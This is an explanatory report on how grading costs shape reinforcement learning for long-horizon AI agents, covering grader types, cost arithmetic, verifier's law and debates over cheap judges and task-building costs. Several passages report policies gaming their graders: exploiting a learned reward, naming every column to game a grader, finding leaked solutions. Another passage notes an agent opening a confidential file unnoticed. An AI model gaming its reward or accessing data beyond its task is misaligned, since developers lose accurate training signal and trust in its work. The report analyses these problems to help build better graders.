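# Grading cost as a constraint on reinforcement learning for long-horizon agents

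## How agents are graded during training and what a grade costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it to turn a model that predicts text into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by running code, clicking through web pages or editing files. A unit test, which is a short program that runs code and checks the result, can score a bug fix at almost no expense. Scoring a spreadsheet that models a merger, however, may require a second language model or a banker to read it.

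Training an agent takes tens of thousands of grades, and sometimes millions. A developer who cannot afford accurate grades for a skill has to train that skill less or grade it with a proxy, a cheaper measure that stands in for the result the developer wants. People disagree about how much this constraint affects what agents can do. The answer depends on what a grade is, how many grades training needs, and who or what produces them.

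### Rollouts, groups and the advantage

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, divides a training system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. The generator runs the policy, the model being trained. The environment, for instance a sealed container with a code repository inside, responds to the agent's actions. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the record of the agent's actions, stated reasoning and observations is a trajectory. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, the reward. The trainer uses the rewards to adjust the policy's weights and sends the new weights to the generator, and the cycle repeats.

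A reward means little by itself, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which Chen and colleagues call the open-source standard, deals with this by comparison. The generator samples several rollouts of the same task, and the number of them is the group size, G. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

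A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The trainer raises the probability of every token in a rollout if the rollout's advantage, A, is positive and lowers it if A is negative. The change is proportional to A, with a cap on how far one update can go. *DeepSeekMath* sampled a group of 64 outputs per question. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual group size today, and 64 for difficult work such as writing low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs).

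If the grader is a unit test, each reward is 1 or 0. When two rollouts in a group of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence on the update. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so training software commonly adds a tiny constant to the denominator to keep the division defined. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail. In both cases, the policy learns nothing from the eight rollouts and grades the developer paid for.

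This is common. In one run by Chen and colleagues on software tasks, with 16 rollouts per problem, every rollout passed on an average of 55% of the problems. If each grade had cost $1, each grade that changed the policy would have cost at least $2.22. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe built on GRPO, drops groups without mixed results and keeps sampling until the batch is full, but the developer still pays for the grades in the dropped groups.

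Hard tasks also waste grades, because every rollout in a group may fail. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 2%, that is about 15% for a group of eight, 73% for a group of 64 and 92% for a group of 128. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training tasks for them. Several gave a similar rule of thumb, wanting at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts before they would call a task usable. So a task at the edge of the policy's ability, where there is most to learn, also needs many grades.

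### Kinds of grader

The cheapest grader to run is a programmatic check, such as a unit test, a comparison with a known answer, or a query on the final state of a database. Most of its cost comes from writing and maintaining it. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of graders for agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes where such checks fail. No list of rules covers every valid answer, and an instruction such as "draw a picture" has no answer key. Each application needs its own code to read its internal state, and a new version of the application may break that code. On live websites, the right answer changes over time, so a stored answer becomes wrong when, for example, a company appoints a new chief executive. A check that looks only at the final answer will also reward lucky guesses, which make the training signal too noisy, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement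 fine-tuning* guide.

When no program can check the work, developers use a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work. It usually follows a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or unmet. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to turn those marks into a reward, which is to add the weights of the criteria met and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Faults carry negative weights. For example, suppose a rubric for a valuation memo lists three desirable features weighted 5, 3 and 2 and one fault weighted −4. If a memo has the first and third features and also the fault, it scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Partial credit matters for the group comparison above because eight memos that would all fail a strict pass-or-fail test may still receive eight different scores. A more expensive grader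 can therefore sometimes make a group useful for training when a cheaper one would have given every memo the same score.

The price of grading depends heavily on which model is the judge. Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading a thousand answers to medical questions costs $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small model that anyone can download, and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial one. Most of the gap comes from Gemma's lower price per token, but part of it comes from the protocol, because Claude graded one criterion at a time and reasoned at greater length.

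A judge that only reads text has trouble grading work that is not text. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares four judge designs on investment-banking tasks that produce spreadsheets and slide decks. One judge sees the trajectory but not the files. Another sees the changed files converted to text, which loses things like the formulas that link one sheet to the next. The other two are agentic judges, which can open files and run tools. A workflow judge follows steps that its designer fixed in advance, while a reactive judge decides for each criterion which file to open and what to compute. Dücker and colleagues built a reactive judge, Gandalf, which works in the same environment as the agent it grades, using a copy of the files so that it cannot alter the originals. Because such a judge is itself an agent doing a task, its costs resemble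 those of running an agent.

Human experts cost even more. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on economically valuable work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison between pieces of work, and two experts still agreed only 71% of the time. Pairs of bankers agreed 92.1% of the time when Dücker and colleagues had them judge narrow yes-or-no criteria, but each task had between 67 and 128 criteria, and a senior reviewer still had to settle the disagreements.

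The last kind of grade is a real-world outcome, such as whether a marketing plan raised sales or whether a reorganised codebase was easier to maintain six months later. This grade may cost very little money, since someone only has to look up a number, but it arrives after weeks or months, when the policy that produced the rollout has long since changed. Training tolerates some lag. Chen and colleagues allowed a rollout to be up to 16 training steps old in two of their runs, but a busy run completes 16 steps in hours or days.

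This ordering by price usually holds, but not always. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared the cost of three ways to grade one evaluation of coding agents. Human graders cost $1,297.50 even at $15 an hour, the agentic judge cost $30.58, and the plain model judge cost $29.63. The plain judge was barely cheaper than the agentic one because it could not select what to read.

### A cost model

Developers train on a set of tasks and may go through the set more than once. The cost of one task in one pass is

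G × (rollout cost + running cost of a grade) + build cost / number of passes

where the running cost is what each grade costs to produce, and the build cost is what it costs once to create the task and its grader. The *grading share* is the part of the combined cost of a rollout and its grade that goes to the grade:

grading share = running cost of a grade / (rollout cost + running cost of a grade)

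The following example uses invented round numbers to show the spread. It assumes a group size of 64 and a cost of $1 per rollout, which is not far from the average of $0.60 that Dücker and colleagues paid on their banking tasks. It leaves out the build cost for now.

| Grader | One grade | 64 grades | Rollouts and grades together | Grading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | $0.01 | $0.64 | $64.64 | 1% |
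| Strong model judge | $1 | $64 | $128 | 50% |
| Expert, one hour at $100 an hour | $100 | $6,400 | $6,464 | 99% |

Having the expert grade a thousand tasks once each would cost about $6.4 million and take 64,000 working hours, or about 32 years of full-time work for one person. Small fees also add up. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates that a web-search fee of 3.5 cents per graded sample would total $344,064 over 300 training steps of 32,768 samples each.

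The grading share limits how much a cheaper grader can save. If the share is 5%, free grading would cut the running bill by only 5%, and a developer would do better to look for savings in the rollouts. If it is 90%, free grading would let the same budget pay for ten times as many attempts. Any claim that grading cost holds back a skill therefore depends partly on this share. The share should count grading costs only for rollouts that reach the grader. Many never do, and these add to the cost of generation but not of grading. In one of their runs, Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they had started as unfinished or broken.

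Build cost, unlike running cost, is spread over every pass that uses the task. A task that costs $1,000 to create, within the $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quote, adds $100 per pass if the developer uses it for ten passes and $1,000 if they use it for one. Spending more on building a task can also reduce its running cost. Suppose a programmatic check costs $500 more to write than instructions for a model judge but saves $0.99 per grade. The developer recovers the extra $500 after about 505 grades, or during the eighth pass at 64 grades per pass. The task may not last that long, though. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once the policy succeeds at it about 70% of the time.

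### Money, hardware and waiting time

The model above includes only the dollar cost of a grade. Grading also occupies machines and delays the training loop, and the expense, machine use and delay may not rise and fall together.

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* shows how the cost of a programmatic check differs from that of a model judge. Customers who trained the o4-mini model were charged $100 for each hour of the training loop, including rollouts, grading and weight updates. A programmatic check adds only to the hourly charge, while a model judge also adds a separate charge for its tokens. The guide notes that a judge that reasons before answering may take ten times as long as one that does not, and the customer pays for that extra time as well as the tokens.

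A developer that runs the judge in-house also has to pay for its hardware, which can sit idle because rollouts finish in bursts. In a test of *RollArt*, a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set aside four of 32 GPUs for a small judge with seven billion parameters. Those four GPUs ran at 7.4% of capacity on average, together doing about a third of the work one GPU could do. In a second test, the team moved the judge to a pool that other jobs could also use and gave its four GPUs to the rollouts, which doubled the rollouts' share from four to eight. Average rollout time per training step fell from 158 seconds to 77, so the main drawback of reserving GPUs for the judge was that the rollouts couldn't use them.

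Ranking graders by waiting time gives yet another order. In Gao, Zhao and colleagues' *RollPacker* (2025), an earlier system from the same group, grading took 5% of each training step for mathematics, 7% for tasks with a small model judge and 13% for code. Code took longest because its grader, though a programmatic check, had to run the programs. These tasks involved single written responses, and rollouts took up around 70% of the time. When agents use tools, their processors stand idle while a web page loads or a command executes. Wan and colleagues use those gaps by having their judge start processing screenshots during the rollout. This cut the overhead, most of which was waiting for grades, from 18.3 seconds per round of interaction to 7.9. Such overlap shortens the wait for a grade but does not make the grade cheaper. With a human expert, it does little even to shorten the wait, since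 64 hours of grading take one expert more than a working week. To finish in an hour, the developer would need 64 experts on call.

### Why longer tasks change the bill

Long-horizon tasks take an agent tens to hundreds of actions, or would take a person hours. The banking tasks in Dücker and colleagues' study take a banker five hours on average. A grader that reads the whole trajectory costs more on longer tasks because it has more to read.

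A longer task also makes the rollout more expensive, so grading does not automatically take a larger share of the total cost. An agent normally rereads its history before each action. If each of T turns adds m tokens, the agent processes roughly mT²/2 tokens, whereas a judge that reads the finished trajectory once processes only mT. If the agent and judge use the same model, such a judge costs less than the rollout, and its relative cost falls as the task gets longer. Grading becomes expensive when the judge rereads the trajectory for each of k criteria. It then processes kmT tokens, or 2k/T times the agent's total, which is eight times as many for 100 criteria and 25 turns. Providers charge less for text that a model has just processed, which lowers the cost of both the rollout and the grading. One of the judges that Dücker and colleagues tested resent the full trajectory for every criterion,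 at about 357,000 tokens a request, and they stopped the run when a single task came to $189.

Past a certain trajectory length, the obstacle to grading is how much a model can take in at once, rather than price. Agents that work from screenshots reach this limit early. Wan and colleagues measured the largest single request that each of three judges made and extrapolated to a limit of 128,000 tokens. One judge would reach it at about 90 images, another at about 160, and their own at about 700. Their judge first condenses each step into a few lines of text, then looks up individual screenshots as needed. They also found that adding more screenshots from the same trajectory made verdicts worse even when the decisive one was always included, so a judge may become unreliable well before it reaches the token limit.

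A grader that inspects only the final state avoids most of this cost. A test suite costs the same to run whether the agent took ten steps to repair the code or five hundred. The saving is smaller for work like the banking tasks, where hours of labour produce several files that a person or an automated grader must check against a hundred-line rubric. A final-state grader also misses anything that leaves no trace there, such as an agent opening a confidential file on its way to a correct answer.

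Longer tasks can also require more grades. A single reward at the end of a long rollout gives every token in it the same advantage, including the tokens that were mistakes. Developers can grade individual steps instead, as *DeepSeekMath* did for mathematics and as Wan and colleagues do for computer use, but then the number of grades grows with the length of the trajectory. Long tasks are also easier to fail, so developers may need to grade more rollouts to find a success. If any mistake fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 96% of the time will finish 25 steps about 36% of the time and 100 steps less than 2% of the time. With 25 steps, a group of eight rollouts nearly always contains both successes and failures. With 100 steps, it takes a group of 64 or more to have a fair chance of even one success, so the developer needs at least eight times as many grades for the task on which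 each grade is likely to cost the most.

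## The view that grading cost decides which skills get trained

### Verifier's law

The best-known source for this view is Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. From this he concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He calls this "verifier's law" and lists five properties that make a task easy to train on.

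| Property | Wei's meaning | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Whether a right answer exists |
| Fast to verify | Checking one solution takes a few seconds | Speed of checking |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Capacity for checking |
| Low noise | The check closely tracks the quality of the solution | Accuracy of the grade |
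| Continuous reward | The check can rank many solutions to one problem | Detail of the grade |

Grading speed and capacity do not depend on whether a right answer exists. Wei's example is a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A developer can partly buy accuracy and detail by writing more tests or hiring more graders. Wei never mentions money, so reading his law as a claim about price requires a small inference. An expert who needs an hour per grade is too slow by Wei's standard, and checking many solutions at once would require paying many experts.

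Wei argues that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates that each carry a lot of information, and that slow checks allow few updates. The essay's evidence is weaker than this explanation. Wei notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

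Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, applies similar reasoning to jobs. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify the steps. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the best predictor now is whether a model can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so a new attempt can begin; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning an automated process can score each one. Automation ties the last condition to cost, because a banker can score one attempt at a merger model but not hundreds of thousands. On tasks that fail these conditions, models have to improve through imitation or through generalisation from other training, and Karpathy expects those tasks to "lag by comparison".

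### Uncheckable and costly to check

People use "unverifiable" both for work that has no right answer and for work whose right answer takes a lot of time or money to establish. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) use "non-verifiable" only for areas like writing and strategy, where no clear right answer exists. They treat biology and semiconductor manufacturing separately, because experiments in those fields can give definite results but there is a limit to how fast they can run. They therefore expect reinforcement learning to take much longer to have an effect there.

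Paying for more expert grades can reduce random errors, but it can't resolve disagreement about what the work should achieve. Experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time. If their verdicts were simple yes-or-no answers with independent errors, that rate would fit experts who are each right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right about 92% of the time, at three times the price. But if the experts disagree because they want different things from the work, extra votes only show which preference is more common.

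Whether a check is affordable also depends on how often someone has to make it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. It sorts work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it. The paper is about the use of agents, where a firm might check each piece of work once. A bank can easily justify paying someone $100 to review a merger model before a deal, but a developer training an agent to build such models would have to pay for a review on every rollout. The view examined here is about skills like this one, which people routinely check but can't check cheaply enough to do so millions of times.

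### The argument in five premises

Neither Wei nor Karpathy sets the argument out formally. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Training a skill by reinforcement learning takes very many grades.
2. Developers have limited money, hardware and time.
3. The price of an accurate grade differs between skills by orders of magnitude.
4. Given two skills of equal value, a developer will buy more training for the one with cheaper grades.
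5. A skill improves mainly through training on that skill, and training on other skills makes up little of the difference.

It follows that skills with expensive grades will fall behind, unless developers find a cheaper measure to train them on.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, illustrates the numbers in premise 1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million grades. At the illustrative prices used earlier, those grades would cost about $53,000 with a programmatic check, $5.3 million with a strong model judge and $532 million with an expert, who would need about 2,700 years. The outputs were single written answers to problems in subjects like mathematics and coding, so an agent's training run may be smaller. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that a hard software task might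 take 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, though a reader thought the resulting total was ten or a hundred times too low.

The condition of equal value in premise 4 matters because developers do not choose training domains by grading cost alone. Mathematics is among the cheapest domains to grade, yet one person told Barber and Denain that it "might be shrinking" as a training domain, and a founder said that mathematical skill transfers poorly to other work.

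### Where developers select for cheap grades

Selection begins when developers commission tasks. A founder who sells training environments told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected demand for office workflows to explode for that reason. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that this kind of training started with mathematics problems, which are easy to grade, and that coding environments are now the most sought after. They describe SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks made automatically from public code changes. Its pipeline starts with 450,000 proposed changes and keeps 21,336, or just under 5%. A change must come with tests, at least one of which fails before the change and passes after it, so even a useful change is excluded if it has no tests. Other filters, such as the requirement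 for a clear description of the problem, have little to do with grading.

Some of what Kourabi and Patel report fits the view less well. Laboratories hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write tasks and rubrics, and sometimes to grade the model's solutions. Paying an expert once for a rubric that a model judge applies thousands of times saves money on grading, but paying the expert to grade does not. Spending on photography, music and design has also picked up, although unit tests can't measure whether a song is good.

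Developers select again when they choose what goes into the training mix. DeepSeek's researchers said they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because long evaluation times slowed training. The obstacle was this delay rather than the price of running the tests. They reported no large gain over their previous model on software engineering benchmarks, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

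Grading cost was a lesser consideration when the same team trained for helpfulness, which needed a trained model as the grader. They included that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because they found that longer use could lead the policy to exploit it. For reasoning tasks they avoided such graders altogether, citing both exploitation and the computing needed to retrain them. These reasons are connected, because a developer has to replace or retrain a grader once the policy has learned to fool it, which adds to the cost of accurate grading.

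A skill without an affordable grader may still be trained through imitation, the weaker path Karpathy describes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that training a model to imitate good trajectories is more practical when those are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get.

The last choice is which grader to use for a skill the developer has decided to train. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a model to repair code without running any of it. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the model's patch matched the patch human programmers had written. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still near zero at the end of training, so the similarity score at least gave the model something to learn from. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also graded patches without running tests, and its researchers recommended this as a way to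 scale up training. They got better results when a language model judged similarity of meaning than when a program compared the text. *SWE-World* (2026) has a model predict what the test results would be.

Each of these graders is a proxy for working code, and similarity to a reference patch is an imperfect proxy. *Dockerless* (2026), a study of graders for coding agents, includes a patch that fixes the problem but looks different from the reference.

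The constraint on running tests has since eased. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) added training in which agents' patches face real tests, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training steps that may need 512 software environments at once. This is probably partly because the task changed. A model that writes a patch in one response needs no environment of its own, so running tests means setting one up just for grading. An agent that edits and runs code already needs the environment, and testing its final patch adds little work. In this case, moving to longer tasks reduced the relative amount of extra work needed for an accurate grade. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* also describes supplementing the tests with comparisons by the model itself, which lengthened training by about 20%.

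### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wei's starting observation has exceptions. The intuition that checking is easier than doing often comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, are very hard to solve. But NP includes only problems chosen because they are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier in general. For other tasks, checking can be harder than doing. A computer can easily multiply two large primes, but there is no known fast way to confirm that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. Wei acknowledges such cases, noting that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

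A common reply is that whoever sets the task can ask for more than the answer. For example, a number said to be the product of two primes is easy to check if the primes are supplied with it. A research report can link every claim to a passage in its source, and a client can send back work that is too obscure to check. Others can also help the checker by pointing out faults, since confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it.

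This reply is persuasive when the extra evidence covers the whole answer, as the two primes do. It is less persuasive for something like the security of a large program, where a grader can confirm one flaw without learning whether there are others. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it rewards the policy for any flaw that gets past the grader.

The grading-cost argument requires the cost of checking to differ between skills. It holds even when checking a task costs more than attempting it, and in those cases the constraint is tighter. These exceptions are a bigger problem for Wei's optimism, because they reduce the number of valuable tasks that count as easy to verify.

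### Two predictions and the weakest premises

The argument predicts that skills that are expensive to grade will lag behind equally valuable skills that are cheap to grade. It also predicts that when developers train the expensive skills on proxies instead, agents will learn to exploit the proxies. Catalini and colleagues expect something similar across the economy, with agents producing work that satisfies measurable proxies but violates what people intended. It would count against the view if a skill that is expensive to grade kept pace and careful grading confirmed that the improvement was real.

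A lag alone would not prove the view right, since a skill can lag because developers neglected it. In a talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". The article's example is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it attributes to OpenAI's choice of training data. Few tasks are cheaper to grade than chess, so grading cost cannot explain why GPT-3.5 was bad at it.

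Premise 5, that other training makes up little of the difference, can be challenged. If training on tasks that are cheap to grade also improves performance on tasks that are expensive to grade, developers can leave the expensive ones ungraded. Patel and Kourabi cite OpenAI's o3 model, which could work out where a photograph was taken without explicit training for it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports evidence that supports the premise. Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, only from 50.1 to 55.8. The final stage, which included the helpfulness reward, raised it from 62.1 to 87.6, though that stage also changed other things.

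Premise 3, about the cost of an accurate grade, may be weaker still, because developers can change that cost. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance makes a slow check quick. *Tev* (2026) applies the idea to professional work that involves several related files. Its developers start from a known correct result, introduce controlled errors, and ask the agent to repair them, so that a program can grade the repair exactly. They built 1,170 environments in seven domains this way, but all are synthetic, and someone has to write and validate more components for each new kind of workflow. Grading cost may also matter less than the argument assumes. Plesner and colleagues argue that training tolerates a cheap grader's mistakes, and in *Dockerless* an agentic grader took only 7.2% of the time per rollout.

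## The views that cheap graders suffice and that the real cost lies in building them

Two views deny that the running cost of accurate grades decides which skills get trained. The first is that this cost is a temporary problem, because model prices keep falling and training can work with imperfect grades. The second is that good grading is expensive, but most of the expense lies in creating a task with a robust grader, which a developer pays for once and can reuse many times. Companies that sell training tasks are prominent proponents of both views.

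### Why running costs might stop mattering

The argument for cheap graders starts with falling prices. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of any fixed level of AI capability falls fast. Applying a given rubric requires a fixed level of capability, so a judge good enough to do it this year will cost less next year. If the price halved every six months, for example, a $1 grade would cost 25 cents after a year and about 6 cents after two.

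But Epoch AI also notes that harder tasks often need more steps, so a developer who moves the policy on to harder tasks has longer trajectories to grade. Cheaper models also lower the cost of rollouts, so grading may remain the same share of a smaller total. They don't lower the cost of an expert's time, so falling prices help most with skills that a model can already judge well.

A small judge may be able to grade a larger policy, because a rubric breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones. Checking whether a valuation uses the discount rate on its assumptions sheet takes much less skill than building the valuation. Such judges cost little to run. Plesner and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B took about half a second of GPU time to grade each answer to a medical question. At that rate, grading 96,000 answers, roughly the number in one of their training runs, would take 14 GPU-hours and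 cost about $40 at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour. An agent's trajectory takes longer to read than these single written answers.

Cheap judges vary in accuracy. When LangChain, which sells software for building agents, compared judges on legal work, a DeepSeek model came close to Claude Opus at about a thousandth of the cost. Claude Haiku, also cheaper than Opus, was far too lenient, with a false-pass rate of 48.4% when it judged one criterion at a time. Developers need some trusted grades to tell a good cheap judge from a bad one. Plesner and colleagues cite a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showing that a judge no stronger than the model under evaluation can at best halve the number of correct grades the evaluator needs. The theorem applies to evaluating a model rather than training one, but developers have to do both.

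If no existing small judge is accurate enough, a developer can train one to copy a larger judge's verdicts, as *VeriFine* (2026) and *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) did.

### Why training can tolerate wrong grades

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain with a simple case how a policy can learn from a faulty grader. Suppose that, with probability p, the grader reverses every verdict in a group, so that passes become failures and failures become passes. A reversal turns each advantage A into −A, and the average advantage is

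(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

If the grader's error rate p is 20%, a rollout whose correct advantage is +1.73 gets about +1.04 on average. As long as p is below 50%, the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. The cap on the size of each update complicates this, but in the paper's experiments on short programming problems, error rates of up to 20% did little damage.

If a grader errs at random on each rollout with probability p, and about half the rollouts succeed, a developer needs around 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 2.8 times as many at 20%. Suppose a rollout costs $1, a grade from a judge that never errs costs $1, and a grade from a cheap judge costs $0.01. A rollout and an accurate grade together cost $2. Getting the same amount of signal with the cheap judge costs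 about $1.58 at a 10% error rate but $2.81 at 20%. If the accurate grade came from a $100 expert, the cheap judge would be far less expensive at either error rate. The argument for cheap graders is therefore most persuasive for the skills that are most expensive to grade, provided that a cheap judge's errors on those skills are random.

A grader's errors may well be systematic. If a judge consistently gives long answers higher scores, it rewards length in every group, and more rollouts only train the policy further toward long answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye acknowledge that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots of this kind.

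Plesner and his co-authors on the two papers all work for Handshake AI, though Plesner is also at ETH Zurich. The company supplies experts who write tasks and rubrics for AI laboratories, and Barber and Denain list it among the older data suppliers that now also sell training environments. A rubric is worth more to a customer who can apply it cheaply, so Handshake AI has an interest in the papers' conclusion. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), academics at New York University and Yale, reached a similar conclusion in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a judge with 1.7 billion parameters could train a policy to a higher score than a judge with 8 billion could.

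### Mechanize's calculation

The best-known argument that the real cost lies in building graders comes from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for software engineering and sells them to leading AI laboratories. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), compares the price of a task with the price of the compute a laboratory will spend on it.

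They start with the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model. A laboratory that uses its hardware for training gives up the chance to sell tokens at such a price, so they treat it as the true cost of computing. They then estimate the length of a rollout. An attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, took about 20,000 tokens, and newer training tasks took about 100,000. Since Epoch AI had found lengths growing fivefold a year, they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. With a group size of 64 and five uses of each task, the sum is:

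500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per pass

$480 × 5 passes = $2,400 over the life of the task

At the then typical length of 100,000 tokens, five passes would have cost $480. This fits their statement that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient.

They argue that a laboratory that spends $2,400 training on a task it bought for only $100 is putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. Suppose a better version of the task costs $1,000. The total rises from $2,500 to $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the policy learns at least 36% more from it. If training cost only $100, the total would rise from $200 to $1,100, and the policy would have to learn at least 5.5 times as much. A more expensive task is therefore easier to justify when rollouts are expensive.

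It is harder to say how much more expensive. In a standard economic model of complementary inputs, the result is proportional to s^a × c^b, where s is spending on tasks and c is spending on computing. The best ratio of s to c is a/b, whatever the budget. This supports Erdil and colleagues' prediction that spending per task on both will rise in proportion, but the ratio could as easily be one to ten as one to one. The dollar amounts also depend on the group size. With 16 rollouts per group, the computing would cost $120 per pass and $600 over five passes.

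The calculation includes no running cost for grades, which is reasonable for software tasks with tests, Mechanize's business. But a model judge at $1 per grade would add $320 over the five passes, and an expert at $100 per grade would add $32,000, far more than the task and the computing cost together. The build-cost view therefore depends on whether people can turn expert judgement into a grader that runs cheaply.

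### What makes a robust grader expensive

A grader can fail by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work, and its builder has to anticipate both. *Verifier engineering is the moat*, an essay by the training-data supplier Pareto, includes a task in which the policy must find the columns of a dataset that give away the answer. If the grader rewards every correct column without penalising wrong ones, a policy can score highly by naming all the columns. Another grader might reject a correct number because it is submitted as text instead of an integer. Neither mistake is hard to fix once noticed, but finding them takes repeated testing against real attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to exploitation as the most important mark of quality. One founder called maintaining quality while expanding "the number one bottleneck" and said that finding experts was easier than managing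 them and checking their work.

Audits suggest that sound tasks are scarce. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their code's change history, where an agent might find the solution. They plan to audit such environments, so they have a stake in the problem. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the training-data industry, OpenAI checked 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which already had tests that cost almost nothing to run, and found substantive faults in 59.4% of the problems.

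The labour is also expensive. Mechanize's job advertisement *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers $300,000 a year for an entry-level post designing tasks and writing their graders. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about $150 an hour, so $2,400 would buy 16 hours of one designer's time before overheads.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) is the source of Redwood Research's guess that a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Greenblatt thought it could be reasonable to spend about the same order of magnitude on building the environment as on the rollouts. When a commenter pointed him to Mechanize's essay, he agreed with its direction but thought it overstated how much would be spent on the average environment within a year, perhaps by ten times or more.

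Another reader then compared the two calculations. Mechanize's 320 rollouts per task fell within Greenblatt's range, but at $7.50 each they cost far more than he had assumed. The reader defended the higher figure, noting that hard software tasks often use millions of tokens. Greenblatt replied that companies also train on many smaller tasks, and that the prices they charge customers could easily be three times their computing costs. He conceded that the gap was much smaller for the hardest software tasks.

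Those two corrections are enough to explain the difference. At a third of Grok 4's price, or $5 per million tokens, a rollout of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50 and 320 rollouts cost $160. Mechanize's $2,400 may be realistic for a demanding task in a flagship model's training but far too high as an average.

Greenblatt also expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for reinforcement learning. He said they already had an industrial process for buying computing but could not effectively expand spending on environments in a short time. If he is right, companies may spend little on environments because they can't buy enough good ones, rather than because they place little value on them. Mechanize makes a similar point about scarcity.

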